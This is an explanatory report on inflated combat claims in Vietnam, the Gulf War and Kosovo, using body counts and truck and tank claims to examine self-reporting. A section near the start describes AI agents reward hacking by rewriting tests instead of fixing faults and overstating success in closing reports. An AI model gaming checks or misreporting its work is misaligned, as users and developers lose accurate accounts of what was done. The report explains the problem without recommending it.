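# Overclaimed combat results: Vietnam body counts, Gulf War Scud hunts, Kosovo tank kills, and the lesson for AI agents that report their own success

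## What is a combat claim, and how can it be checked?

A combat claim is the first report of an attack's results by the people who carried it out, such as the number of enemy soldiers killed or of trucks, tanks or missile launchers destroyed. Armed forces depend on these reports because often nobody else is close enough to see the results while the fighting lasts. In several modern wars, the claims were much higher than later checks could support. This report covers the counts of enemy dead in Vietnam, the trucks that American aircrews reported destroyed on the Ho Chi Minh Trail (the North Vietnamese supply route through Laos), the hunt for Iraqi Scud missile launchers in 1991, the tank and missile-interception claims from that same war, and NATO's attacks on Yugoslav armour in Kosovo in 1999. A related problem has since appeared with AI agents, which also report on their own work and whose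 developers train them by rewarding success.

A combat claim may be true even if nobody could confirm it, or false even if an assessor accepted it, as when a tank counted as destroyed drives away the next morning. Much of the disagreement over these episodes comes from overlooking one of these possibilities. The terms that distinguish them are easiest to learn from a single attack.

### From the cockpit to the press conference

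On 8 April 1999, in the third week of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the American pilot Phil Haun was flying an A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, over western Kosovo. He describes the flight in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019). The crew of a radar aircraft had told him about a convoy of fifty vehicles, which turned out to be refugees. They then relayed a report that a Predator drone had spotted a tank and two armoured personnel carriers near his position. Haun found one large and two small armoured vehicles approaching a junction in a village and locked an infrared-guided missile on to the large one, which looked on his cockpit screen like a self-propelled gun (an artillery piece on a tracked chassis) rather than a tank. He fired, then lost sight of the missile once its motor had burned out. The vehicle burst into flames, with sparks and black smoke that he took for a secondary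 explosion, caused by ammunition or fuel inside the target. A review of the missile's video after the flight confirmed that the target was "likely" a self-propelled gun.

A mission report is the account an aircrew gives of a flight when it returns, and a claim is the result given in that report. Haun had some 2,000 hours in the A-10 and had taught others to use its weapons, but he still thought a mission report was "at best an informed guess" without better sensors or an observer on the ground.

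The squadron's report then enters battle damage assessment, the military process of estimating what an attack did to its target. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998), which sets out the doctrine of that period, divides the work into stages. The unit that made the attack first estimates the physical damage, and may recommend an immediate second attack, before passing its report to a cell of specialists, mainly intelligence analysts. They compare the report with weapon video, reconnaissance images, intercepted signals and any accounts from ground observers. A higher command then estimates what the target can still do, how soon the enemy can repair it and, finally, how the damage affects the larger system it belongs to. American forces still teach the subject separately, and the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) takes five days.

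Analysts can double count a destroyed target, recording it as two or more, if several strikes hit it before anyone has reported on the first, or if several sources report on the same strike.

The people along the chain want different things from the number. A crew needs to know whether it must go back, and would presumably like credit for having gone. The analysts want to know whether the target needs another strike. A U.S. Air Force guide gives the commander's question as "How good of a job are we doing and what is next?" These are two questions, and an overly favorable answer to the first can lead to a wrong answer to the second. The guide also gives the desired outcome of assessment as "a satisfied commander, staff, and operators". This no doubt means satisfied with the service, but these are also the people whose work is being assessed.

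Next, staff combine the individual results into a total. In the Kosovo campaign, staff in Europe sent video, images and damage data over computer networks to Washington for the daily summaries that the Joint Staff briefed to the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. *True Blue* (2000), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes this reporting in some detail. Rebecca Grant, who wrote the article to defend NATO's count, had consulted for the Air Force on the analysis of the campaign, so the article is more reliable on the procedure than on the quality of the result.

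Officials then gave the totals to the press. Kozaryn (1999), in *NATO Pummels Serb Military, Damage Toll High*, reported on two days of these briefings in May 1999, at the Pentagon and at NATO headquarters in Brussels. She wrote that the strikes had "removed" a stated percentage of the artillery that Serb forces had massed along part of Yugoslavia's border. An analyst would have to ask whether the guns were wrecked, damaged or just moved. By this point officials are using the number as evidence that the campaign is working. The number also matters to the armed services, because whether aircraft can break an army in the field without ground troops affects doctrine and, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted, the simulation models used to plan new munitions.

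### Attacked, claimed, validated, found

A figure for "tanks hit" can be based on any of four quantities, which get smaller from the first to the last, usually by a large amount.

"Targets attacked" is the number of targets at which someone aimed a weapon. Even this number is hard to establish, because staffs tend to count flights instead. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, spoke of about 3,000 missions over Kosovo (CBS News, 1999), but a mission could include several airstrikes. Haun, for example, made 73 airstrikes in 28 missions. A success rate per mission is therefore quite different from a success rate per strike, and public statements do not always make clear which is meant.

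Targets claimed is the number that crews reported hitting. In Clark's account pilots claimed hits on 1,955 of those missions.

A validated strike is a claim that an assessor accepted under stated rules of evidence. For Kosovo, the main rule required support from at least one source other than the aircrew's own report. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NATO's analysts used fifteen kinds of second source, including cockpit video, findings on the ground, images taken after the strike, intelligence reports and statements from forward air controllers, who direct other aircraft to targets. The 1991 Gulf War had a similar but narrower rule. A pilot's report needed video from the aircraft or imagery from another source, and ground liaison officers reviewed the claim. The Gulf analysts had to track more than 41,000 airstrikes on Iraqi forces in Kuwait using paper records.

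A two-source rule is a real safeguard, but the two sources may not be independent. Cockpit video comes from the same aircraft, at the same angle and height, as the pilot's impression. A forward air controller could be another pilot circling overhead, as Haun was, with the same reasons to mistake a well-made dummy for a tank. Agreement between two such sources shows that something was hit, but it is weaker evidence of what was hit. Grant rightly insisted that a claim that fails the rule is not necessarily false. A crew may have destroyed a gun under cloud, with no camera on it, and have no other evidence to offer.

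To turn strikes into a count of vehicles, NATO's analysts logged a claim as a multiple strike if it lay within two nautical miles of another vehicle strike. This rule guards against double counting, but it could count two tanks a mile apart as one. It could still count a damaged tank twice if its crew moved it five miles before it was struck again.

"Wrecks found" is the number of wrecks that people saw in person. Counting them takes a ground survey, an inspection of the attacked sites on foot, usually after the fighting. NATO's team visited 429 locations in Kosovo and interviewed witnesses, The Independent reported. The newspaper's breakdown divides the reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns into five groups. The first group left a wreck at the site. The second had support from several sources but no wreck. The third repeated hits that another report had already covered. The fourth,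 which was larger than the third, could not be confirmed either way. The fifth was a few strikes that had hit decoys, dummies built to look like real targets. NATO's published total for tanks was the sum of the first two groups, and nearly all the remaining dispute about Kosovo concerns the second.

That total is also misleading because NATO counted tanks and self-propelled guns together. The vehicle that Haun attacked on 8 April was a self-propelled gun, so if the total included it, newspaper readers would have taken it for a tank.

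### Hit, damaged, out of action, destroyed

A hit means that the weapon struck the target or landed close enough to affect it, whatever the effect was. Damage can range from scorched paint to a ruined engine. A vehicle is out of action when it cannot do its job, whether for an hour or permanently. It is destroyed when its owner has lost it altogether. The Kosovo survey called this a catastrophic kill, meaning damage so severe that the vehicle is not worth recovering or repairing.

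Physical damage and loss of function need not go together. In the U.S. Air Force's worked example, an attack structurally damages 40 per cent of one wing of a headquarters building. That wing holds the communications equipment, so the headquarters can no longer command, and units at the front have to use slower and more vulnerable means of communication. With armoured vehicles, visible damage often causes only a temporary loss of function. A tank with a broken track is out of action, and will look it in a photograph, but its crew may have it running again within the week.

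Crews differ in how they use "hit" and "kill". Haun reported most of his strikes as hits, and was reluctant to write "kill" unless he had seen both a direct hit and secondary explosions. Such careful wording tends to get lost as reports move up the chain of command. Twenty years later, Haun himself described the tanks that NATO had validated without finding a wreck as "severely damaged". Validation established that a second source supported the strike, but not how badly the tank was damaged, and nobody was able to check the damage to most of these vehicles.

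### What each kind of check can miss

Cockpit video shows the impact, or the missile's last view before it. The video may not distinguish a good decoy from a real vehicle, and it ends too soon to show whether a vehicle that was hit moved again. Crews dropping unguided bombs over an area may have no useful video.

Images from satellites, drones or reconnaissance aircraft show the site independently of the crew's account, sometimes within hours. But clouds block most cameras, and the enemy may tow the vehicle away before the images are taken. A tank can also look intact from above when its crew is dead and it has a hole the width of a fist.

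Captured records show an assessor the losses that the enemy's own clerks recorded, but they aren't always available. After the Second World War, American investigators of the bombing of Germany worked extensively from German documents. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), commissioned by the U.S. Air Force but led by a civilian scholar, Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University, had no such material from Iraq. The survey conceded that even the number of tanks and guns destroyed was open to dispute, and doubted how far the files of Saddam Hussein's government could be trusted if they ever came to light.

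Analysts can estimate losses by comparing enemy inventories from before and after the fighting, such as the equipment lists that states exchange under arms-control treaties. This method can miss losses that the enemy has replaced or prefers to hide, and it wrongly counts vehicles that broke down or were scrapped as combat losses.

A ground survey is the most reliable way to check whether a wreck exists, but it can miss equipment removed before the surveyors arrive. In 1944, American troops in France could walk over a battlefield within hours of an air attack. But in Kosovo, the survey team began work in early July 1999, about two weeks after the deadline for the Yugoslav army to withdraw, and how much damaged equipment that army took with it is still disputed. Haun added that the peacekeeping force hauled away wrecks without examining them properly.

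In 2010 Haun did his own survey, returning to six of the places he had attacked. At the village junction two brothers, both former fighters of the Kosovo Liberation Army, told him that the gun had burned to the ground and that Serb troops or peacekeepers had towed the other damaged vehicles away. One said he had watched the strike from three kilometres away. Witness accounts matched the mission reports wherever Haun had seen the target himself, but not in the one case where he had inferred it from heavy-vehicle tracks leading to a large metal barn. Haun called the evidence anecdotal and biased, and it is weak, because he visited only six sites, all near main roads, eleven years after the strikes, and the witnesses had good reason to welcome the bombing. The pattern is still plausible. The pilot made an honest mistake about what the target was, and counting explosions would not have exposed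 it.

For trucks on a supply route, the U.S. Air Force called totals from mission reports "probably the poorest method used in analysis". The degree of damage varies too much, and assessors rarely know how many spare trucks the enemy has.

### AI agents and success-based reward

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and reports on them. A user might ask one to repair a faulty program and, an hour later, read a message that the fault is fixed. Developers train such models partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program, another model or a person) judges each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make whatever led to a passing grade, or success-based reward, more likely. But a grader can judge only what its check covers.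 If the check is whether the repaired program passes a set of tests, an attempt that rewrites the tests earns the same reward as one that fixes the fault, and training reinforces both equally. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward by satisfying the check without doing the intended task. A model can do this without intending to deceive anyone. The agent's closing message corresponds to the mission report, and if the grader relies on that message, a confident statement of success can help earn the reward.

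### The episodes

| Episode | Period | Thing counted | Who reported | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam body counts | 1960s to early 1970s | Enemy dead | Ground units and their commanders | Pentagon and intelligence analysts, later historians |
| Ho Chi Minh Trail | Late 1960s to early 1970s | Trucks destroyed or damaged | Aircrews | Air Force and intelligence analysts |
| Scud hunt | January and February 1991 | Mobile launchers (vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles) | Aircrews and special forces | Gulf War Air Power Survey, UN weapons inspectors |
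| Gulf War tanks and Patriot | January and February 1991 | Armoured vehicles destroyed, missiles intercepted | Aircrews, US Army | Intelligence agencies, congressional auditors, university scientists |
| Kosovo | March to June 1999 | Tanks, personnel carriers, artillery | NATO aircrews | NATO's own strike assessment and ground survey, journalists |
| AI agents | 2020s | Tasks completed | The agent | Graders, developers, outside evaluators |

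## Were the Vietnam body counts inflated?

Many of the body counts were inflated. Officers who made them and generals who received them have said so, some very bluntly. It is harder to say whether the American total of enemy dead was also too high, because a great many enemy soldiers died where nobody on the American side could count them.

### Why the army counted the dead

An army that fights along a front can show its progress on a map. South Vietnam had no front for most of the war. American and South Vietnamese troops fought North Vietnamese regulars and the National Liberation Front (NLF), the southern communist movement whose fighters the Americans called the Viet Cong. A village could be under government control by day and NLF control by night.

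Washington also never permitted large ground invasions of Laos or North Vietnam. The historian Edwin Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* that this led American commanders to place much of their hope in attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers in the South faster than the other side could replace them. The point at which losses overtook replacements was called the crossover point. Enemy strength at the end of a month equals strength at the start, plus new recruits and arrivals from the North, minus losses, so past the crossover point it would fall every month. If it fell far enough, the communist leaders might decide they could not win and give up. That last step was a guess about politics, and the rest of the calculation depended on the enemy's starting strength, replacements and losses, none of which Americans could observe directly.

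Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, was determined to publish a figure for enemy losses and to claim that the figure rested on real data. Its most important data by far were counts of bodies on the battlefield, and the reported number of enemy dead became known as the body count.

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had made his name with statistical analysis in the Second World War and wanted briefings full of numbers. In the early 1960s the favoured measures were the ratio of the two sides' losses and the ratio of weapons each captured from the other. A unit that reported a captured rifle could be asked to produce it, and Moïse considers the figures for captured weapons much more reliable than those for enemy dead.

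Historians disagree about how far General William Westmoreland, who commanded MACV from 1964 to 1968, relied on the body count. Jon Askonas, in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (War on the Rocks, 2017), objected to the picture of him as obsessed with it. MACV collected more than 180 measures, including a monthly rating of each hamlet's security, and Westmoreland knew that the body count had weaknesses. Askonas, who relied mostly on Gregory Daddis's book *No Sure Victory*, thought the real problem lay in the lower-level units that did the counting.

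### From the battlefield to Saigon

After a fight, soldiers searched the ground, if they could, and their commander radioed in the number of enemy dead, which was then passed up through battalion, brigade and division. *Testimony of Michael O'Mera (Capt, US Army)*, given to a hearing on war crimes, describes the division's part in this process. In 1969 O'Mera worked in the operations centre of the 25th Infantry Division at Cu Chi, where he received the brigades' reports and posted them on the maps. He briefed the division's commanders daily and passed the reports on to II Field Force, the corps-level headquarters above the division. Even if an officer in his position added the numbers correctly, he had no way of seeing the bodies.

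MACV then assumed that for every 100 known dead, another 28 enemy soldiers had wounds so serious that they would die after leaving the battlefield or never fight again. By 1967 it had raised this figure to 35. Some allowance was reasonable, since an army loses its badly wounded as well as its dead. But the allowance also multiplied any error in the count, so a commander who invented 100 dead removed as many as 135 soldiers from MACV's estimate of enemy strength.

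Commanders had reasons to invent kills. MACV pressed its units hard for high counts, and an officer who reported low ones damaged his chances of promotion. Askonas adds that field commands usually lasted six or twelve months, too short to show results in building roads or winning support for the government. The body count was the one measure a commander could reliably raise before his superiors evaluated him.

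H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, had commanded a battalion in Vietnam. In a television interview in 1991, he said that he and his fellow officers all knew they had lied about the body count. After a battle, people would call him on the radio and ask for the number. If he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up because they had to report something, and eventually he would give them a figure such as 250 so they would stop asking. The caller had a superior waiting for a number, and it is not clear from this account that anyone in the exchange wanted to deceive the President.

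At the hearings published as Vietnam Veterans Against the War's *Winter Soldier Investigation* (1971), a veteran named Henry testified that his unit had posted a bounty for a body count after a long spell without one. Antiwar veterans organised the hearings, and one witness's account of one unit shows only that such bounties could happen.

Veterans have also given evidence against the claim that the counts were inflated. *Myth body counts were falsified* is by a veteran who served with several units during his tour. He recalls that a senior officer had to verify every report of enemy dead before it was accepted. More than once, his crew hauled bodies out of remote places on the back decks of their tanks so that an officer from battalion or brigade could see them. There is no reason to disbelieve him. The counting rules, or at least their enforcement, varied from unit to unit, and a tank crew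 could move bodies in a way that an infantry platoon on foot could not.

### What the generals and the younger officers said

Two surveys give a broader view than these individual memories. Douglas Kinnard conducted the better-known one in 1974 and published it in 1977 as *The War Managers*. Kinnard was a retired brigadier general who had become a political science professor, and he had been chief of operations analysis on MACV's operations staff in 1966 and 1967.

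According to Frank Jones, who taught at the U.S. Army War College, Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, from separate brigades up to MACV. He promised them anonymity and later interviewed some of those who replied. He left himself out of the survey, according to his obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013).

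Of the generals who answered, 61 per cent said body counts were "often inflated". Fifty-five per cent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each death on the American side, a misleading way to estimate progress. One general described the false reporting as "a blot on the honor of the Army", and another called the count fake and totally worthless.

Sources differ on how many of the 173 generals replied. Jones and a blogger's *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (2007) both give a response rate of 64 per cent, while the bookseller World of Books, in its description of *The War Managers*, gives 67 per cent, a difference of about five generals. On either figure, roughly 70 generals said that the counts were often inflated, so even if all those who did not reply would have disagreed, about two in five of the whole group held this view.

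A higher response rate would not have fixed the survey's other limits. Kinnard asked how often units inflated their counts, not by how much, so a general could tick "often inflated" whether he had in mind an extra tenth or a doubling. Generals also rarely saw the bodies themselves, so many of them must have been judging from what subordinates told them and from numbers that looked wrong. But they had little to gain from saying that the figures were false, since they had reported those figures to their superiors during the war and some had presumably earned promotion with them.

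They also had some reason to worry about being identified. After the book came out, Westmoreland called Kinnard several times to ask which general had made a particular comment, and Kinnard refused to tell him. In 1983, when Westmoreland was suing CBS for libel over a documentary about wartime intelligence, the network's lawyers subpoenaed the questionnaires. Kinnard hired lawyers to resist the subpoena.

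Westmoreland himself ordered the second survey in April 1970, when he was Chief of Staff of the Army. He asked for a review of the officer corps' ethics and competence after what he called "several unfavorable events". The resulting *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), by the US Army War College, took ten weeks and drew on questionnaires from 415 officers, about 250 of whom also took part in group discussions. The sample was heavy in well-educated officers with above-average ratings, and the study's staff did not claim that it represented the whole officer corps.

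A panel of judges sorted the officers' written comments by theme, and distortion of reports was the most common, with 189 mentions. The theme covered all kinds of reporting, so this total doesn't measure how many of the 415 officers thought the body count was false. Officers complained most often about inflated personnel evaluations, and the War College staff listed the body count as a further example, along with absences without leave and ratings of village security.

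The direct evidence on the body count comes from discussions that four teams, each made up of a faculty member and a student, held at six Army posts. The War College debriefed each team before it could compare notes with the others. One team reported that the body count provoked some of the most violent reactions it encountered, particularly among young combat officers just back from Vietnam. Officers spoke of daily quotas. Some said superiors had called their count inadequate and sent them back to do it again. Others said brigade commanders had ordered them to recheck a count and raise it.

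One officer almost came to blows with an adviser to the South Vietnamese army over a severed arm. They were sorting out pieces of bodies, and whoever took the arm would get credit for the kill. The death was real, but if both men had received credit, the totals would have included it twice.

The captains told the same team that they feared the President was making decisions on totally invalid information. This is one team's summary of what it heard, with no count of how many officers said each thing. But the officers were describing orders they had received themselves, so they were closer to the events than most of Kinnard's generals. Together, the two surveys make it very hard to blame false counts on a few bad officers. They don't measure what share of the counts was false, and no later survey could have recovered that figure.

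### Operation Speedy Express

Operation Speedy Express is the case where the numbers themselves give the most reason for doubt. The 9th Infantry Division conducted it from December 1968 to May 1969 in the Mekong Delta, the densely populated rice country south of Saigon. Major General Julian Ewell, whom Askonas calls a body count enthusiast, commanded it for most of that time. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured, but recovered only 748 weapons.

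That is one weapon for every fourteen or fifteen reported dead. Even if every weapon had come from a different dead fighter, and none from a prisoner or a hidden store, soldiers would have recovered weapons from fewer than 7 per cent of the people they reported killing. The weapons count is the more trustworthy of the two figures, so the gap is a reason to question the body count.

Some possible explanations for the gap are innocent. Survivors often carried off the weapons of the dead because rifles were scarce. A weapon dropped in a canal or a flooded paddy was hard to find. Helicopter crews and artillery killed people in places that soldiers did not search afterward. The NLF also had porters, clerks and political workers who might be unarmed, and MACV included some of these categories in its figures for enemy strength. Other possible explanations would discredit the count. Units may have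 reported deaths that never happened, counted the same dead twice, or killed civilians and reported them as the enemy.

An analyst can't distinguish between these explanations from the ratio alone, but could learn something by comparing divisions that fought in similar country against similar opponents, because innocent causes should affect them all about equally. Without such a comparison, a ratio of fourteen to one justifies only an investigation.

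Kevin Buckley and Alexander Shimkin investigated the operation for Newsweek, whose June 1972 article cited an American official's estimate that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians. The Army's inspector general reviewed the matter the same year. He found no way to determine a precise number but thought a fairly solid case could be made for between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. The public did not learn of this estimate until the journalist Nick Turse reported it decades later.

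Civilians made up between 46 and 64 per cent of the division's claimed dead if all of those casualties were deaths and the division counted all of them as enemy. Both conditions are uncertain, because "casualties" can include the wounded and some dead civilians may never have been counted. Still, the official estimate agrees with the evidence from the weapons, and it came from within the Army, which had good reason to prefer a smaller number.

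Counting dead civilians as enemy soldiers also inflated the body count, even when the number of bodies was right. If a soldier reported ten dead villagers as ten dead guerrillas, a colonel who flew in to verify the report would find ten bodies. Robert Gard, an officer interviewed for a documentary series that Askonas reviewed, said that when the body count is the measure of success, people tend to count every body as an enemy soldier. The journalist Deborah Nelson, who studied the Army's files on war-crimes allegations, includes the body count and the indiscriminate use of firepower among the policies she says led to atrocities.

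Officials in charge of pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under government control, were furious because they thought the operation had undone years of work. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor at MACV, gave Ewell a higher command, II Field Force, so O'Mera's division was now sending its daily counts to Ewell's headquarters. Kinnard joined that headquarters in May 1969, first as artillery commander and then as chief of staff.

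### Could the total still be right?

Moïse accepts that exaggeration was common and sometimes wild, but he argues that the American total for enemy losses may still have been about right because, in his judgement, uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the false ones in the reports. American forces used artillery and bombing on a huge scale and could seldom inspect the target areas afterwards. Disease must also have killed a substantial number of enemy soldiers. Even after infantry fights, the communists might have carried off their dead, or the fighting might have left no chance to search the ground. Moïse thinks it should have been obvious that fewer than half of communist soldiers' deaths happened where American or South Vietnamese troops could have counted them.

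In an invented example, 1,000 enemy soldiers die in a month and troops have the chance to count 400 of them. If the units report 1,000, the total is right, but 600 of the reported bodies are inventions, duplicates, civilians or guesses. On Moïse's premises, if honest counting would have found fewer than half of the dead, a reported total that matched the true number would mean that more than half of the reported bodies were unsupported.

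Moïse's account implies, though he does not say so, that even a roughly accurate total would not make the individual counts reliable. The number of bodies a battalion invented depended on its commander and his superiors, while the number it missed depended on terrain, weather and how much of the killing was done from the air. These errors might cancel over eight years and a whole country but still differ widely in any one province or month. A general who used the counts to decide which of his brigades was fighting well, or which officer deserved promotion, therefore could not rely on the errors to cancel.

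Askonas reaches a similar conclusion about the total with a different argument. He estimates, based on what is now known about North Vietnamese losses, that the American figures were off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. He argues that the largest share of the reported dead came from artillery and bombing, and that those deaths were assessed in a more controlled and conservative way than the ones reported by small infantry patrols, where inflation was easiest. On this view, Westmoreland was more or less right about the total but wrong to call the counts conservative.

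The two arguments are hard to reconcile on artillery and bombing. Moïse thinks these caused most of the deaths missing from the count, because nobody could go and look, whereas Askonas thinks they produced the most dependable part of the count. If troops seldom inspected the target areas, even a conservative figure for the dead there was an estimate based on few counted bodies. Askonas also shows no calculation for his 15 to 20 per cent, so a reader cannot tell whether he compared the whole war or certain years, or how he treated civilian deaths. Moïse's claim is safer because it is vaguer. He says that the errors roughly balanced, or that the uncounted deaths were perhaps the larger error, and gives no percentage.

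### Hanoi's figure

The American count can be checked against the Vietnamese government's statement that communist forces had 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing in the war. The American claim, which Moïse takes from the Pentagon analyst Thomas Thayer, is 851,000 communist soldiers killed between 1965 and 1972. That is lower than the Vietnamese figure, which would be surprising if the American count were wildly inflated.

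But the two figures cover different things. Hanoi's official total covers 1954 to 1975 and may include soldiers who died of malaria on the way south. The American claim covers eight years and only deaths from hostile action. If the claim were 20 per cent too high, the true figure would be about 709,000, and other years and causes would have to account for some 390,000 of Hanoi's dead, which is plausible enough. If the claim were double the truth, they would have to account for about 675,000, which is much harder to believe, though nobody can rule it out without a breakdown by year and cause. Hanoi's total is therefore evidence against the most extreme accusations, but it can't distinguish an error of 5 per cent from one of 30 or rule out an undercount.

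Hanoi's numbers may not be based on records. Moïse points out that both are rounded to the nearest 100,000, which suggests rough estimates. He says only that they are not obviously inconsistent with the American claim.

Other estimates vary widely. *Vietnam War*, a compilation of published death tolls, lists figures from 500,000 to 1.1 million for North Vietnamese and Viet Cong military deaths. The historian Guenter Lewy estimated 666,000, but he allowed that as many as 222,000 of these could have been South Vietnamese civilians whom the Americans had mistaken for the enemy. That would leave 444,000 communist soldiers. Disagreement about who the dead were can therefore change the estimate by more than the entire error Askonas allows.

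After the fighting stopped in Kosovo, NATO could send a team to look for wrecked tanks, but nobody could do the same for the dead of Vietnam. A burned-out tank is easy to recognise and stays where it is unless someone tows it away. In Vietnam, soldiers and villagers buried bodies within days, often in unmarked graves, and the remains of a guerrilla in farmer's clothes look like those of a farmer. There were also far too many sites to search, because American aircraft dropped about 3.2 million tons of munitions on South Vietnam alone. Even the victors, who have controlled the whole country since 1975, apparently could not find many of their own men, 300,000 of whom are missing.

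Lack of access also made the counts hard to check. After the communists won the war, American investigators could not inspect the battlefields, and the South Vietnamese government, which had published few statistics during the war, no longer existed. North Vietnam and the NLF released few detailed figures during the war or afterward.

Late in 1967 MACV discovered that it had been understating the combat deaths of its South Vietnamese allies since at least the beginning of 1966, even though their army had rosters, hospitals and American advisers. MACV had relied on South Vietnamese reports that counted men who died soon after being hit but left out those who died after reaching medical care. The correction raised the figure for 1966 from 9,469 to 11,953, an increase of 26 per cent. Anyone who claims that an estimate of the enemy's dead is accurate to within 15 or 20 per cent is claiming more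 accuracy than MACV first achieved with its allies.

### What the count could not measure

The best case for the American figure is probably that the total was roughly right even though the individual reports were unreliable. A count can also measure the wrong thing even if every report is accurate.

The crossover calculation, for example, required the enemy's strength as well as its losses, and in 1967 MACV's strength figures were badly wrong. By that summer, its own analysts and those of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could not justify a total below about 400,000, counting guerrillas, part-time militia and political workers as MACV had always done. The official number, which MACV had given to the press, was 297,000. Westmoreland and Abrams, then his deputy, worried about how the press would react to an increase and suggested leaving out the militia. In October MACV dropped both the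 militia and the political workers from the total, which fell to 235,852.

The pressure also affected the figures for regular troops. In August, MACV's chief of intelligence, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that the figure for combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend", saying he was convinced that this was the enemy's true condition. He may well have believed it, since anyone who trusted the reported losses had reason to expect a shrinking enemy. A false body count could therefore make a false strength estimate look more plausible.

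On 31 January 1968, as the communists began the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, MACV listed 55,744 North Vietnamese regular soldiers in the South. By July its analysts had revised the January figure to 93,501, which meant the original count had missed about two in every five soldiers. Different people inflated enemy losses and understated enemy strength, but both errors made victory look nearer in the crossover calculation.

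Askonas argues that the Americans greatly underestimated how many casualties the North Vietnamese leaders would accept and how far the communists could control their own losses by choosing when to fight. A commander who can break off a battle can keep his losses below his replacements for as long as he likes, though he accomplishes less. The enemy therefore had partial control over whether the war reached the crossover point, where its losses would exceed its replacements. These factors mattered more than correct figures for losses and replacements, from which Westmoreland still could not have learned how many casualties Hanoi would accept.

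Counting also changed what people did. Moïse writes that in 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. The patrols moved to waters crowded with fishing boats, where they could search many quickly, and away from places where they were more likely to find the NLF. They could raise their totals without falsifying any searches. Similarly, a division commander could raise his body count by sending out more aggressive patrols and firing more shells, and could report every death truthfully, while the people whose support the government needed turned against it.

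Moïse estimates that communist military deaths were about twenty times American ones, and surely more than twice the American and South Vietnamese deaths combined. North Vietnamese troops still took Saigon in April 1975, though by the logic of attrition the communists' losses should have been enough to defeat them.

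## How many trucks did bombing destroy on the Ho Chi Minh Trail?

Nobody can give a reliable number, but it was almost certainly far smaller than the U.S. Air Force announced. For the dry season of 1970–71, its most successful by reported results, the Air Force at first claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,926 trucks in southern Laos, about six times as many as its own analysts thought were operating there.

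Americans could hardly ever inspect bombing results on the trail from the ground, as soldiers sometimes could when counting bodies in South Vietnam. Because Laos was officially neutral, the United States relied mainly on aircraft to attack some 12,000 miles of roads and paths, much of it under jungle too thick for pilots to see through. The Pentagon hoped electronics would make up for this.

### From the sensor to the bomb

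Igloo White, a system that detected trucks by their noise and vibration, cost about $1.7 billion and used some 20,000 battery-powered sensors, according to Rosenau's study for the Air Force, *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001). Far fewer sensors worked at any one time, because the batteries ran down within weeks and aircraft had to keep dropping replacements. *The War against Trucks* (2005), by the Air Force's official historian, Nalty, puts the main array at just over 800 sensors in 1970–71.

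Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings along known roads. Acoustic sensors came down by parachute, hung in the trees and detected engine noise. Seismic sensors buried themselves on impact, leaving only a weed-like antenna above ground, and detected the vibration of passing vehicles. Their signals were too weak to reach the ground station, so a circling aircraft relayed them to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. Two IBM computers there matched each signal to the recorded position of the sensor that sent it.

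Analysts then had to rule out false alarms from wind, thunder and animals, especially frogs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). If the sensors in a string went off one after another, analysts could work out a convoy's speed and direction and predict when it would reach a given point. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes.

The aircraft bombed areas rather than individual trucks. Brigadier General William Evans, who handled sensor matters for the Air Force, told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could not locate each truck accurately. Because "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets", he said, crews used weapons that covered the whole zone where the trucks should be.

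Aircrews reported the results of their own strikes, usually at night and often from above cloud. A wartime Air Force study, available online as CHECO (2020), gives results for Commando Bolt, the operation that used sensor signals to direct strikes on moving convoys. From October 1970 to April 1971, crews reported destroying 338 trucks in 2,586 strikes, or one truck for every seven or eight strikes. Over a slightly different period, weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 per cent of the strikes on trucks. Air Force analysts considered the crews' reports conservative, but had no other measure to compare them with. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, which was responsible for the campaign, said in 1972 that he didn't think anyone could prove Commando Bolt had killed a single truck.

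The blind bombing was therefore poorly documented, but it cannot explain the large totals. Crews claimed to have destroyed about 10,000 trucks that season and damaged a similar number. Commando Bolt contributed only 338 of the trucks claimed destroyed, or about 3 per cent. Most claims came from crews who could see their target, either directly or on a screen. Crews of the AC-130 gunship, a transport aircraft with side-firing guns, claimed 12,741 of the 20,926 trucks. The aircraft carried a low-light television camera, an infrared sensor and a device that could detect truck engines from ten miles away. Its crews used information from Nakhon Phanom but found most of their targets themselves.

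### The Air Force's figures

| Period | Trucks claimed | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 10,472 destroyed or damaged | Rosenau |
| Dry season 1968–69 | 6,000 destroyed or damaged | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Dry season 1969–70 | 10,000 destroyed or damaged | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Dry season 1970–71 | 20,926 destroyed or damaged, later cut by 1,500 | Nalty |
| October 1970 to May 1971 | 25,000 destroyed, and many more damaged | Rosenau |
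| Four dry seasons, 1968 to 1972 | 46,000 destroyed or damaged | Nalty |

The 1966–67 figure dates from before Igloo White was fully working. Crews in that period reported finding 49,371 trucks, so they claimed to have hit about one in five of them.

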